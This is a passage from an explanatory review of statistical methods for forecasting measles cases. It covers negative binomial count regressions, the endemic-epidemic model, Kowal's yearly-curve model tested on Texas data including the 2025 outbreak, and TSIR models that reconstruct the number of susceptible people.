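*Time Series Forecasting of Measles Incidence in Pakistan, 2014–2024* (2026) analyzes cases in Pakistan, another country where measles is endemic, to identify patterns and the reasons the disease keeps returning.

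### Poisson and negative binomial counts

Count regressions replace normal errors with a distribution for whole numbers, so they never give a probability to negative cases. The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its average, μ. The negative binomial distribution arises when the underlying average itself varies, for instance because one infectious child went to school and another stayed at home. If that average follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape r, its own variance is μ²/r. Adding the Poisson variance gives the negative binomial's total of μ + μ²/r, in which the second term matters most when counts are high:

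| Average count | Standard deviation, Poisson | Standard deviation, negative binomial with r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 7 | 22 |
| 500 | 22 | 205 |

When r is 6 and the average is two cases, the choice between the Poisson and negative binomial distributions hardly matters. With an average of 500, the 95 percent interval runs from about 457 to 544 under the Poisson distribution and from about 180 to 975 under the negative binomial. As the average grows, the Poisson standard deviation keeps shrinking as a share of it, but the negative binomial standard deviation never falls below 1/√r of the average, or 41 percent when r is 6.

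### Regression on past counts

A count regression predicts the average count from known quantities. For 646 weeks of measles in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, *Generalised Linear Models Driven by Latent Processes* (2026) uses a trend and pairs of sine and cosine terms with periods of 52, 26 and 13 weeks. Each pair adds up to one wave, whose height and timing are estimated from the data. Because the regression predicts the logarithm of the average count, adding a wave multiplies the average itself. A wave with a height of 0.7 roughly doubles the average at its peak and halves it at its lowest point.

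Seasonal terms alone give the same forecast whether last week had 2 cases or 200. The North Rhine-Westphalia model therefore adds an unobserved process, correlated from week to week, that moves the average up or down. An autoregressive count regression uses the last count directly:

μₜ = νₜ + λ × yₜ₋₁

Here ν is the background number of cases, and λ is the expected number of new cases for each case in the previous period. If a period is about as long as the time between successive cases in a chain of transmission, λ is close to the effective reproduction number, Rt.

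Suppose ν is 3.5, λ is 0.65 and last week had 20 cases. The forecast is 16.5 cases for next week and 14.2 for the week after, and forecasts for later weeks approach 10. To find a prediction interval for several weeks ahead, the forecaster draws a random count for next week from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 16.5, uses it to calculate the following week's mean, and draws again. After thousands of repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated counts for each week form that week's 95 percent interval.

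### The endemic-epidemic model

Held, Höhle and Hofmann extended this regression to several places at once in 2005. Their endemic-epidemic model, often called hhh4 after its software function, divides the expected cases in district i into three parts:

μᵢ,ₜ = eᵢνₜ + λyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + φ × sum over other districts j of (wⱼᵢ × yⱼ,ₜ₋₁)

The first part is the background, scaled by the district's share of the population, eᵢ. It covers cases that the model cannot link to earlier reported ones, such as infections from abroad. The second part comes from recent cases in the same district, and the third from recent cases in other districts, weighted by how closely the districts are connected (w). *Monitoring measles infections using flight passenger dynamics in Europe* applies the same equation to 32 countries instead of districts.

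*hhh4*, an introduction to the software by Meyer, Held and Höhle, fits the model to weekly measles counts from 17 districts in the Weser-Ems region of north-western Germany in 2001 and 2002. The estimate of λ is 0.645. In week 22 of 2001, the region had 46 cases. The model's average for week 23 is 34.7 cases, of which 29.7 come from cases in the same districts the week before (46 × 0.645), 1.9 from neighbouring districts and 3.2 from the background. Over the two years, these three parts account for 76, 9 and 15 percent of expected cases.

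The counts were very overdispersed, with a dispersion parameter r of about 0.5. Doubling the share of children starting school unvaccinated multiplied a district's background cases by an estimated 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 4.9).

Meyer and colleagues then tested three versions on the second quarter of 2002. They scored each version twice, once after fitting it to all the data and once with genuine one-week-ahead forecasts, refitting every week. The table gives the average ranked probability scores, for which lower is better:

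| Model | Fitted to all the data | One-week-ahead forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| With vaccination, population and distance effects | 0.731 | 0.765 |
| With separate effects for each district as well | 0.638 | 0.763 |

The most flexible version fitted the data best, but the basic version had the best forecast score. The difference between their forecast scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). A calibration test found no significant miscalibration in the most flexible version's forecasts (p = 0.42), but the 221 forecasts cover only 13 weeks, so they contain less information than 221 independent forecasts would.

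*A spatio-temporal approach to short-term prediction of visceral leishmaniasis diagnoses in India* (Nightingale, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kind of model on a parasitic disease that sandflies transmit. It reports 12,048 one-month-ahead forecasts of monthly cases in 502 local areas in the states of Bihar and Jharkhand for 2017 and 2018. The 50 percent intervals covered 85.7 percent of counts and the 80 percent intervals covered 94.6 percent, both well above their targets, as is common when most counts are very low. The average ranked probability score was 0.420, compared with 0.657 for a model with only population and a trend. These scores are in cases, so they cannot be ranked against those from Weser-Ems.

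### Time steps and excess zeros

Weekly data don't match the timing of measles transmission well, because successive cases in a chain of infection are about 12 days apart. This week's patients will cause some cases that appear next week and others that appear the week after. *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction* (2019) found that a weighted combination of several earlier periods considerably improved performance in both of its applications.

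Robert, Kucharski and Funk (2022), in *The impact of local vaccine coverage and recent incidence on measles transmission*, used daily counts of 14,461 confirmed and probable cases in France from 2009 to 2018. Their model weights each case from the previous 50 days by how likely that delay is between two linked cases. In their preferred version, 73 percent of cases came from transmission within a department (a French administrative area), 24 percent from other departments and 3 percent from the background. The probability integral transform histograms for the last two years were nearly flat for forecasts three and seven days ahead. At 14 days they were U-shaped, so the forecasts missed too many extreme counts. Fourteen days is longer than the usual time between successive cases, so a forecast that far ahead must allow for infections from people who have not yet become cases.

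Lu and Meyer modelled counts for two-week periods and focused on the many periods with no cases. A state can go for months without measles and then have a large outbreak. Thuringia had no cases in 321 of 364 periods, but as many as 56 in a single period. Their zero-inflated model gives each count a probability γ of being an extra zero, regardless of μ, and otherwise draws it from a negative binomial distribution with mean μ. The expected count is therefore (1 − γ) × μ. In the best version, each additional case in the previous period lowered the odds of an extra zero by 56 percent.

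They compared nine models on one-step-ahead forecasts for 2015 to 2018. The average logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, was 1.71 for the Poisson model, 1.36 for the simplest negative binomial model and 1.33 for the best zero-inflated model. The negative binomial model thus typically gave the observed count about 42 percent more probability than the Poisson model did, although it also had extra seasonal terms. The ranked probability scores of these two models were almost equal, at 1.20 for the Poisson and 1.22 for the negative binomial, and the best zero-inflated model scored 1.13. The Poisson model did so much worse on the logarithmic score because that score penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

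### Why the forecasts depend on the past

These models estimate each coefficient from past years and apply it unchanged to the forecast. In Weser-Ems, the epidemic peaked in the second quarter of 2001 but in the first quarter of 2002. All three models tended to forecast too many cases for the second quarter of 2002, and Meyer and colleagues consider the earlier peak the most likely reason. The Côte d'Ivoire model keeps its extra 608 cases per half-year until 2030, which assumes that whatever raised the counts in 2020 will last a decade. The Nigerian model predicts the same seasonal pattern and similar peaks through 2026 if nothing else changes.

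The autoregressive part has a similar weakness, because λ does not fall as people become immune. If λ stayed at 1.25 per two-week period, 100 cases would become about 33,000 within a year, even in a town of 20,000. If λ is below 1, the forecast falls towards the background level, even while the number of susceptible children is growing. Seasonal terms can move λ above and below 1. In Lu and Meyer's model, Rt rises above 1 in January and is typically below 1 from June to December. But seasonal terms have the same effect in a year with few susceptible children as in a year with many.

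Adding data on immunity helps somewhat. Robert and colleagues found less local transmission in departments with high vaccination coverage and in those with a recent large outbreak, where many people had become immune. In their simulations, a three-percentage-point drop in vaccination coverage raised average annual cases fivefold. With coverage unchanged, simulated case totals for 2019 still ranged from 100 to 11,100, with a median of 1,100.

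Short-term forecasts are affected least because they start from the latest count. When λ is 0.65 a week, that count has a weight of 65 percent in next week's forecast, 18 percent after four weeks and 3 percent after eight. Beyond that, the forecast is almost entirely the background level estimated from earlier years. The prediction interval allows for chance variation around that level but not for a change in the level itself. The problem is acute in the United States, where *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* describes years with few cases alternating irregularly with outbreak years.

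## Modelling each year of counts as a curve

Seasonal time-series models and count regressions usually estimate one seasonal pattern and apply it to every year. But in Texas before the vaccine, the height of the spring epidemic varied greatly from year to year. Kowal's 2019 model allows for this by treating each year's 52 weekly counts as one curve and the years as a sequence of related curves.

Statisticians call a sequence of yearly curves a functional time series because each observation is a function (here, cases by week of the year) rather than a single number. A common approach reduces the past curves to a few shapes, forecasts how much of each shape the next curve will contain, and adds them up. Hyndman and Shang's *Functional Time Series Analysis* provides general software for this, including several ways to update a forecast once part of the latest curve is known. Kowal cites an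 earlier model by Brooks and colleagues that described influenza seasons as smooth curves. The new element in the measles model is a distribution for whole-number counts on top of the curves.

### From curve to weekly count

The count for week t of year i follows a negative binomial distribution, with the dispersion parameter r from the previous section and a mean of exp(θᵢ(t)). The latent log-rate, θ, is the logarithm of the expected count, and nobody observes it directly. It has four parts:

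θᵢ(t) = log Eᵢ + [β₁,ᵢf₁(t) + β₂,ᵢf₂(t) + … + β₆,ᵢf₆(t)] + εᵢ(t)

- **Population.** Eᵢ is the population of Texas in year i. Statisticians call this term an offset. If the population grows by 25 percent and everything else stays the same, expected cases also grow by 25 percent.
- **Seasonal shapes.** Each f has a value for every week of the year, and these values are the same in all years.
- **Yearly weights.** Each β sets how much of a shape a particular year contains.
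- **Weekly deviations.** A random number ε, drawn separately for each week from a normal distribution, lets one week lie above or below the smooth curve.

The shapes are added to the logarithm of the expected count, so they multiply the count itself. Suppose an average year has 300 expected cases in week 8, 900 in week 16 and 60 in week 40. A constant shape is 0.2 all year, and a spring shape is 0.4 in week 16 and zero in weeks 8 and 40. If this year's weights are above average by 2 for the constant shape and 1.5 for the spring shape, the logarithm rises by 0.4 in weeks 8 and 40 and by 1 in week 16. The expected counts become about 450, 2,450 and 90. With different weights, the same two shapes would give a low, flat year.

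### Estimating the shapes

Kowal estimates the shapes from the data, along with the rest of the model, whereas many seasonal models use fixed sine and cosine waves. Each shape is a spline, a flexible curve made of simple smooth pieces, and a penalty on curvature keeps it from following every bump in the counts. The squares of a shape's 52 values must add up to 1, because otherwise an analyst could double a shape, halve its weight and get the same curve. For any two shapes, the products of their corresponding values must add up to zero, which prevents one shape from duplicating another.

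When Kowal fitted the model to all the Texas data from 1928 to 2002, f₁ resembled a sine wave and f₂ a straight line across the year. The others were more complicated, and f₃ partly captured the peak months.

### Linking one year to the next

The weights follow an autoregression from year to year:

βₖ,ᵢ = mₖ + φₖ(βₖ,ᵢ₋₁ − mₖ) + ηₖ,ᵢ

Here m is the weight's long-run average, φ is the share of last year's departure from that average that carries over, and η is the new change. If φ is 0.7 and last year's weight was 1 above average, the expected weight is 0.7 above average this year and 0.49 above it next year. φ must lie between −1 and 1, so the weights drift back towards their averages.

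In the fit to the full data, which also allowed for time trends and the vaccine, the 95 percent credible intervals were 0.45 to 0.89 for φ₁ and −0.527 to −0.003 for φ₂. The prior had given φ₂ only an 11 percent chance of being negative. A likely reason for the negative values is that the measles season continues over New Year, while the model cuts the data there and has no separate rule to make one year's curve meet the next. If f₂ rises from below zero in January to above zero in December, a high weight on f₂ means the year ended with many cases. A negative φ₂ then makes a low weight more likely for the following year, which raises that year's curve in January.

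The positive φ₁ is harder to reconcile with how measles spreads. It means that a strong season tends to be followed by another, whereas a large epidemic leaves fewer susceptible children and often makes the next year's epidemic smaller. An autoregression on two or more previous years could represent more complicated cycles. Kowal mentions this extension but uses only one year because it needs fewer parameters.

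### The shrinkage prior

With six shapes and only a few decades of curves, the model could fit chance features of the past. Kowal limits this with a shrinkage prior, a distribution that keeps weights close to zero unless the data clearly support larger ones. The shrinkage becomes stronger for each successive shape. The prior variance for shape k is

1 ÷ (δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₖ)

where each δ is a positive random number that tends to reduce the variance. If δ₁ were 1 and all the others were 2, for example, the variances would be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to 1/32 for the sixth shape. The data determine how fast they actually fall. An analyst therefore need not find the exact number of shapes, only one that is large enough. In Texas, the weights of the first four were clearly different from zero.

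The prior applies separately to the long-run averages and to the yearly changes, η. For the yearly changes, it also allows heavy tails, so an occasional year can differ sharply from the one before without making the model treat every year as equally volatile.

### Fitting the model with a Gibbs sampler

The posterior distribution, which describes what values of the unknowns are plausible given the data, has no simple formula here. A Gibbs sampler approximates it by drawing each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of all the others. One round has five steps:

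1. Fill in every missing count with a random draw from the negative binomial distribution for that week.
2. Draw a new value of r.
3. Draw an auxiliary number, ξ, for each week from a Pólya-Gamma distribution.
4. Draw a new log-rate, θ, for each week from a normal distribution.
5. Draw new shapes, weights and variances, treating the log-rates as if they were ordinary continuous data.

The auxiliary numbers solve a technical problem. The curve has normal errors but the counts are negative binomial, and the combination gives no standard distribution from which to draw θ. Once ξ is known, however, a count y is equivalent to a normal measurement of θ with the value

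(y − r) ÷ (2ξ) + log r

and a variance of 1/ξ. The new θ then comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted average of this measurement and the curve.

Suppose a week had 500 cases, r is 6 and the current value of θ corresponds to 400 expected cases. A typical ξ is then about 58.5, which gives a measurement of about 6.02, or 410 cases on the original scale. If the smooth curve is at 300 cases and the weekly deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3, the new log-rate comes from a distribution centred on about 390 cases. The next round starts from this new log-rate.

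Kowal ran 30,000 rounds, discarded the first 5,000 because they still depended on the starting values, and kept every fifth round after that, leaving 5,000 draws. Step 5 can use existing algorithms for continuous curves, such as those in Kowal's R package *Dynamic function-on-scalars regression*, which also fills in missing values as it runs.

### Forecasts as missing data

To forecast the rest of a year, the analyst enters the future weeks as missing. Step 1 fills them in as it fills gaps in the records from the 1930s, so each of the 5,000 draws contains one possible version of the remaining weeks. The draws for a given week approximate its posterior predictive distribution, and their percentiles give the prediction interval. The highest week in each draw is one possible peak, so the same draws also give forecasts of the peak.

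The weeks already observed affect the forecast through the current year's weights. As a simplified example, suppose only the year's overall level is unknown, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, and about 300 cases a week are expected. With r at 6, nine weeks of counts give an estimate of the log level with a standard error of about 0.14. If those counts are twice as high as expected, the forecast for every later week rises by about 96 percent.

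Nine weeks of counts provide much less information about the weight of a shape that is near zero until March. That weight remains almost as uncertain as it was on 1 January, so the intervals for spring must be wide. In 1961, the example year that Kowal plots, the intervals widen from March to July, narrow until November and widen again in December.

The curve model treats the weekly deviations as independent of each other, so unlike an autoregressive count regression, it does not base next week's forecast directly on last week's count. A sudden jump in week 9 changes the forecast for week 10 only to the extent that some combination of the smooth shapes can fit the jump.

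### Measles in Texas since 1928

The data come from Project Tycho, a public archive of historical US disease reports. About 10 percent of the weekly Texas counts from 1928 to 2002 are missing. The rest have a mean of 355 and a variance of 628,746. A single negative binomial distribution with that mean and variance has an r of about 0.2, but much of the variance comes from the seasons and from the fall in cases after 1963. Once the curves account for both, the 95 percent credible interval for r is 4.72 to 6.92, so the counts are still clearly overdispersed, but far less than they appear from the raw variance.

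Counts varied most between March and June, and the seasonal pattern disappeared soon after the vaccine arrived. In an analysis with a separate vaccine effect, the yearly decline after 1963 was steepest in those months. Large outbreaks still occurred later. CDC estimated that an outbreak in Dallas, mainly among unvaccinated preschool children, had caused 2,900 confirmed and suspected cases since 1 December 1989. Texas reported 1,097 cases in 1992, 990 of them in one outbreak, according to the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Measles (Rubeola) Data* (2026).

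The state had 95 cases from 2000 to 2024, so at least 92 percent of weeks had none. Ten of the 25 years also had no cases. Kowal still saw a growing risk, because the share of students with a nonmedical exemption from vaccination had risen from 0.45 percent in 2010 to 1.07 percent, or about 50,000 children, in 2018. The forecasting model does not use these exemptions, and its offset counts all residents, including those who are immune.

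### The Texas test

Kowal forecast each year from 1950 to 1980 except 1964, which had too many missing counts. Every method used the data from 1928 through week 9 of the forecast year to predict weeks 10 to 52. In a second test, the methods used data through week 25 to predict weeks 26 to 52. The first test is harder because its data end before the epidemic months begin.

The curve model had six competitors in the comparison of intervals:

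- **Poisson curves** are the same model with r fixed at 1,000, which makes the distribution almost Poisson.
- **Normal curves** apply a model with normal errors to the square root of the case rate.
- **SARIMA** and **square-root SARIMA** use software that selects the number of terms automatically.
- **Negative binomial regression** and **Poisson regression** predict each count from the counts and fitted averages 1, 2, 52 and 53 weeks earlier.

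The table gives the coverage of the 95 percent intervals, followed by their median width in cases:

| Method | Before vaccine, weeks 10–52 | After vaccine, weeks 10–52 | Before vaccine, weeks 26–52 | After vaccine, weeks 26–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial curves | 96%, 543 | 98%, 78 | 96%, 244 | 95%, 32 |
| Poisson curves | 84%, 444 | 94%, 72 | 87%, 202 | 92%, 33 |
| Normal curves | 89%, 1,117 | 89%, 319 | 97%, 353 | 95%, 100 |
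| SARIMA | 79%, 2,947 | 99%, 3,759 | 100%, 2,938 | 100%, 3,707 |
| Square-root SARIMA | 92%, 1,751 | 100%, 1,019 | 99%, 1,189 | 100%, 867 |
| Negative binomial regression | 80%, 600 | 69%, 37 | 94%, 729 | 82%, 36 |
| Poisson regression | 13%, 210 | 8%, 142 | 9%, 154 | 30%, 70 |

Only the negative binomial curves reached 95 percent coverage in all four columns without very wide intervals. Both the curves and the negative binomial distribution seem to have contributed. Negative binomial regression, which uses the same distribution without the curves, had slightly wider intervals for weeks 10 to 52 before the vaccine, but they covered only 80 percent of counts. Poisson curves, which largely remove the extra variation, covered 84 percent. They did far better than Poisson regression, probably because the weekly deviations, ε, add some overdispersion.

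The two count-based curve models also had the smallest point forecast errors before and after the vaccine was introduced. Their advantage was largest in weeks 10 to 20 of the pre-vaccine years, when cases peaked, and smaller when 25 weeks of data were available.

### Simulated data

Kowal also ran the methods on 100 artificial data sets, each with 50 years of 50 time points and a tenth of the counts deleted. Each method had to forecast the last 20 points of the final year. Half of the comparison used nearly Poisson counts (r = 1,000), and the other half used overdispersed counts (r = 10):

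| Method | Coverage and median width, r = 1,000 | Coverage and median width, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial curves | 96%, 20 | 96%, 24 |
| Poisson curves | 93%, 19 | 91%, 20 |
| Normal curves | 77%, 22 | 77%, 26 |
| SARIMA | 92%, 73 | 92%, 97 |
| Square-root SARIMA | 92%, 33 | 90%, 42 |
| Negative binomial regression | 93%, 49 | 94%, 42 |
| Poisson regression | 61%, 24 | 56%, 21 |

These results show that the algorithm works and that normal errors are a poor substitute for a count distribution, even after a square-root transformation. They are weak evidence that the model suits measles, because the artificial data came from the model's own equations, which real epidemics may not follow, and had seasonal shapes that carried over from year to year.

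### How far the results support a claim of superiority

Kowal concludes that the model provides "clearly" superior intervals. The curve model's 96 percent coverage, against 92 percent for square-root SARIMA, does not support this on its own. Misses cluster within years, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. Negative binomial regression's 80 percent coverage is harder to explain by chance. Even if intervals covered either all or none of the counts in each of the 14 years, correctly calibrated ones would miss three or more years only about 3 percent of the time.

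The difference in median width is much larger, at 543 cases against 1,751, but the medians mostly reflect the quieter part of the year, because 32 of the 43 weeks in each forecast come after week 20, when the epidemic was usually past its peak. This favours the curve model, whose intervals are narrow in those weeks and wide in spring. Its intervals for the highest weekly count of the year, for example, had a median width of 2,535. Ordinary SARIMA gives intervals of similar width in all seasons. An average interval score would have included the spring weeks and the size of each miss, but the article does not report one.

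The SARIMA models also had a disadvantage after the vaccine. Kowal fitted them to all the data since 1928, so their estimate of the usual error still included the large epidemics of earlier decades. This is probably why SARIMA's intervals were 3,759 cases wide in years with few cases. The intervals were even wider than before the vaccine, probably because the model used rates per resident and the population had grown. An analyst in 1975 could have fitted SARIMA to recent years only.

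A logarithm would also have been more suitable than a square root for counts this overdispersed, but neither SARIMA nor the normal curves had a version that used one. The seasonal average and last year's value for the same week were included only in the comparison of point forecasts, so the test cannot show how much better the intervals are than those of a simple baseline.

A more serious gap is that Kowal did not test the curve model against models that track the number of susceptible people, despite citing some, including one designed for measles. Those models use births and past cases to estimate how many people are still susceptible before the next epidemic, and they had a good record on pre-vaccine epidemics. The methods that the curve model beat learn only from the pattern of past counts, as it does.

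The test also covers only one large state, where measles was always present before the vaccine. In a smaller state the virus could disappear for months, and the timing of the next epidemic would depend on when someone brought it back. Kowal had to stop at 1980 because of missing data, before the Dallas and 1992 outbreaks. The post-vaccine years mostly show how the methods handled declining counts, and include no return of measles after a long absence.

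In the model's favour, Kowal took several of its prior settings from earlier work on continuous data, so they are less likely to have been tuned to the Texas data. The model also followed the post-vaccine decline without any information about the vaccine, using the yearly weights and the first weeks of each year.

### The 2025 outbreak

Texas's largest measles outbreak since 1992 began in January 2025 in a close-knit community in Gaines County, on the border with New Mexico (Crisp, Milton and colleagues, *Notes from the Field*, 2026). By 18 August, when the state declared it over, the outbreak had caused 762 confirmed cases, 99 hospitalisations and two deaths (Texas DSHS, *Texas announces end of West Texas measles outbreak*, 2025). Nobody appears to have published forecasts of this outbreak from the curve model, but the model's equations show what such forecasts would have depended on.

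Weeks without cases contain little information about a log-rate. For a negative binomial count with mean μ, the precision with which one week measures the log-rate is

μ ÷ (1 + μ/r)

With r at 6, a pre-vaccine week with 300 expected cases has a precision of 5.9. The average week from 2000 to 2024 had 0.07 cases and a precision of 0.07, so the 52 weeks of a typical year total about 3.8. A whole year of recent data therefore carries less information than one pre-vaccine week. If the model were fitted to all the data since 1928, its seasonal shapes would come almost entirely from the epidemics before 1963, while fitting it only to recent data would leave the shapes to be determined mostly by the prior.

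On 1 January 2025, the model would have forecast very few cases. The yearly totals from 2000 to 2024 have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 7. If the underlying level followed a log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of a total of 762 or more would have been about one in four million. Kowal's prior allows yearly changes with much heavier tails. With the heaviest tails it permits and the same scale, the probability would have been about one in 50. Twenty-five years without a large outbreak are too little data to tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the probability would have depended on the choice of prior. In either case, a 95 percent interval would have missed the outbreak.

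A forecast made after nine weeks would have been very different. Crisp and colleagues report 207 confirmed cases by 28 February, whereas the recent average would suggest fewer than one in nine weeks. The first patient fell ill on 20 January (Wang, Rogers and colleagues, 2026, *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak*). Weekly counts therefore rose from zero to dozens within the period the model would have observed, and no flat curve could fit them.

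Using curve shapes from the pre-vaccine epidemics, the model would probably have forecast a further rise in spring and a decline in summer. That is roughly what happened, since the state's declaration that the outbreak was over required 42 days without a new case. But the old pattern reflected school terms and a statewide supply of susceptible children, while the 2025 outbreak depended on when the virus reached one community and how many of its members were unvaccinated.

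If the model had taken its shapes from recent data alone, the forecast could have been far too high. The penalty on curvature favours straight lines on the log scale, where a rising line means exponential growth, and nothing in the equations would stop that growth when susceptible people ran out. If week 9 had 60 cases and the log-rate kept rising by 0.25 a week, the forecast for week 20 alone would be about 940 cases, more than in the whole outbreak.

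A statewide model also cannot represent where the cases were. Texas DSHS's *2025 Measles Data Report* (2025) attributes 414 of the 762 cases to residents of Gaines County. In the outbreak area, kindergartners' vaccination coverage ranged from 77.3 to 94.6 percent by county, according to Crisp and colleagues, compared with 93.2 percent for Texas as a whole. An offset based on the state's population gives the same expected count whether unvaccinated children are spread evenly or concentrated in one place.

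The total number of cases is also uncertain. Texas DSHS lists another 182 potential cases among children in Gaines County in March 2025 that it lacked the information to confirm. Including them would raise the total by 24 percent. Crisp and colleagues think many more cases went unreported because people in the community were reluctant to be tested or to speak to investigators.

Because of the autoregression, the outbreak would then also have raised the forecast for 2026. Texas had 803 cases in 2025, including those unrelated to the outbreak. If the log of the yearly total followed the model's autoregression around the earlier average of 3.8 cases a year, a φ₁ of 0.7 would give a forecast of about 160 cases for 2026. The ends of the interval for φ₁, 0.45 and 0.89, would give about 40 and 450. Texas had 182 cases by 24 June 2026, according to Texas DSHS. That is close to the middle forecast,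 but 136 of the cases were in Hudspeth County, which had no confirmed cases in 2025, and some were among people held in federal detention facilities. The 2025 total gave no reason to expect an outbreak there.

### Later work

The model seems to have had little direct influence on measles forecasting. An undated copy of the publisher's page for Kowal's article lists five citations. No one seems to have published a replication with another state's measles data or a comparison with a model that tracks susceptible people.

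Kowal later took a different approach to counts. In *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*, King and Kowal (2021) transform an unobserved normal time series and round the result down to a whole number. A transformed value of 3.7 becomes a count of 3, and any negative value of the underlying series becomes zero. If that series stays below zero for months, the count stays at zero, which would suit the long gaps between measles outbreaks. The method can also update its forecasts as each new count arrives, without rerunning a Gibbs sampler. King and Kowal applied it to daily drug overdoses, not to measles.

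*Spatially Correlated Analysis of Infectious Disease Outcomes* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model closer to the curve model. It combines negative binomial counts, flexible curves and a Gibbs sampler, and adds links between neighbouring regions. Before fitting, it shifts the regions' epidemic curves so that they line up even if the outbreaks began at different times. This removes the assumption that an epidemic follows the calendar, an assumption that is the curve model's main weakness for measles today. Ma and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 in US states, where data from earlier surges could inform the curve for a state with a later one. Earlier outbreaks are less informative for measles, because one community's outbreak can end at six cases and another's at several hundred.

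## Models that track how many people are susceptible

Another family of models tracks the number of susceptible children, which the curve model does not include. Because a large epidemic reduces that number, these models can forecast a decline while reported cases are still rising. They can also forecast an increase after a quiet year. The best-known example for measles is the time-series susceptible-infected-recovered (TSIR) model, which Finkenstädt and Grenfell introduced in 2000.

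### The TSIR equations

The model moves forward in steps of two weeks, roughly the time between successive cases in a chain of infection. Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, write it as two equations:

expected Iₜ₊₁ = βₜ₊₁ × Iₜ^α × Sₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Bₜ₊₁ − Iₜ₊₁

Here I is the number of new infections in a time step, S is the number of susceptible people, and B is the number of births. The first equation predicts the number of new infections in the next step. The second updates the number of susceptible people by adding births and subtracting infections.

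The contact rate, β, has 26 values, one for each two-week period of the year, repeating every year. It is usually higher when schools are open. The product β × S corresponds to λ in the endemic-epidemic model, but it shrinks as people become immune, so an epidemic in this model eventually ends.

The exponent α is slightly below 1. Lau and colleagues fix it at 0.98, so a hundred times as many infections lead to about 91 times as many new ones. The exponent accounts for uneven mixing among people and corrects for dividing a continuous process into two-week steps.

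The hypothetical city from the first section shows how the equations work together. It has 3 million people and 50,000 births a year, or about 1,923 per step. Suppose β stays constant and 1,000 infections lead to another 1,000 when 200,000 people are susceptible. If 250,000 people are susceptible, 1,000 infections lead to 1,250 in the next step, then 1,560, then 1,941. The number of susceptible people rises slightly at first because births outnumber infections, and starts to fall in the third step. Infections peak at about 9,200 in the 14th step, when about 206,000 people are still susceptible.

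Epidemics also involve chance, so forecasters simulate the model many times to obtain prediction intervals. They do the same with the autoregressive count regression, but here they also update S, the number of susceptible people, after every step.

### Reconstructing the number of susceptible people

Health departments count births and reported measles cases, but they don't count susceptible people, and many infections go unreported. Before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles, so over a long period total infections were close to total births. If a city recorded 500,000 births and 300,000 measles cases in ten years, about 60 percent of infections were reported, and there were about 1.67 infections for each reported case.

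Dong and Wakefield (2020), in *Estimating efficacy of measles supplementary immunization activities via discrete-time modeling*, set out the method as a regression:

total births so far = constant + κ × total reported cases so far + (Sₘ − average S)

The analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Add up all births, and separately all reported cases, from the start of the record to each month m.
2. Fit a straight line through the two running totals. Its slope, κ, is the number of infections per reported case, and 1/κ is the reporting rate.
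3. Take the vertical distance from the line in each month. This is how far the number of susceptible people was above or below its average.
4. Estimate the average itself from the transmission equation, since the regression does not supply it.

Suppose the same city then has 100,000 births and 48,000 reported cases in two years. The cases represent 80,000 infections, so the number of susceptible people has grown by 20,000, and the next epidemic is likely to be larger.

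To account for vaccination, Dong and Wakefield add to the susceptible population only the children who reach nine months without effective protection. They assume that a first dose protects 87 percent of those who receive it. With 70 percent coverage, 10,000 nine-month-olds add 10,000 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.87), or 3,910, susceptible people. A mass vaccination campaign removes a share of the people still susceptible, and the model estimates that share from the fall in cases afterwards.

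The reconstruction works best where people leave the susceptible group mainly through infection. In the United States today, far more leave through vaccination. About 3.6 million children are born there each year, so an error of one percentage point in estimated vaccination coverage for a single year's births amounts to about 36,000 children, roughly five times the number of measles cases reported in 2026 up to early December. Case counts this small cannot correct such an error, so forecasters have to rely on vaccination records and blood surveys.

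### How a 10 percent error grows

Suppose the true number of infections stays at 500 per step, but the estimate of S is 10 percent too high. The forecast for the first step is 550. The second step starts from 550 and uses the same inflated S, so its forecast is about 604, and the third is about 662. After six weeks, the error has grown from 10 percent to about a third (the forecast is 1.33 times the true number if α is 1, and 1.32 times if α is 0.98). After half a year, the forecast would be three times the true number.

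This calculation ignores the fall in the number of susceptible people as infections occur. In the full model, the extra forecast infections would make that number fall faster, which limits the error later on but can also make the forecast epidemic end too early.

An error in S does less harm if it was just as large throughout the past data. If S has always been 10 percent too high, the fitted β is about 9 percent too low (1 ÷ 1.1 is 0.91), and the two errors cancel in the first equation. Recent errors that the fitted β does not reflect are more dangerous, and a change in reporting can produce one. Suppose the reporting rate in the hypothetical city rises from 60 to 66 percent, but the analyst continues to use 60. The 50,000 infections a year now produce 33,000 reported cases, which the analyst converts to 55,000 infections. The model therefore subtracts 5,000 too many people from S each year.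 After four years, its estimate of S is 20,000 too low, which is 10 percent of the 200,000 people who are actually susceptible.

### Carrying uncertainty about reporting into the forecast

Many forecasters convert reported cases to infections using one fixed reporting rate. Dong and Wakefield criticise an earlier Pakistan model for doing this, because treating an estimated rate as exact makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

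They found that the data could not separate the reporting rate from the other unknowns, so they use two stages rather than estimating everything together. The first stage, the regression, gives an estimate of κ and its standard error. The second fits the rest of the model with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm (the class that includes the Gibbs sampler) and draws a new value of κ from the first stage's distribution in every round. Each simulated future therefore has its own reporting rate.

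To test the effect of drawing the reporting rate at random, researchers simulated eight years of measles in a growing population, with a vaccination campaign at the start of the fourth year and true reporting rates of 1, 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent. For each rate, they fitted the model to the first six years and forecast the last two, once with random draws of the reporting rate and once with the true rate. The prediction intervals were wider with random draws at every reporting rate. The difference was largest at 70 percent, where the first-stage estimate happened to be least certain and random draws also made the point forecasts much worse.

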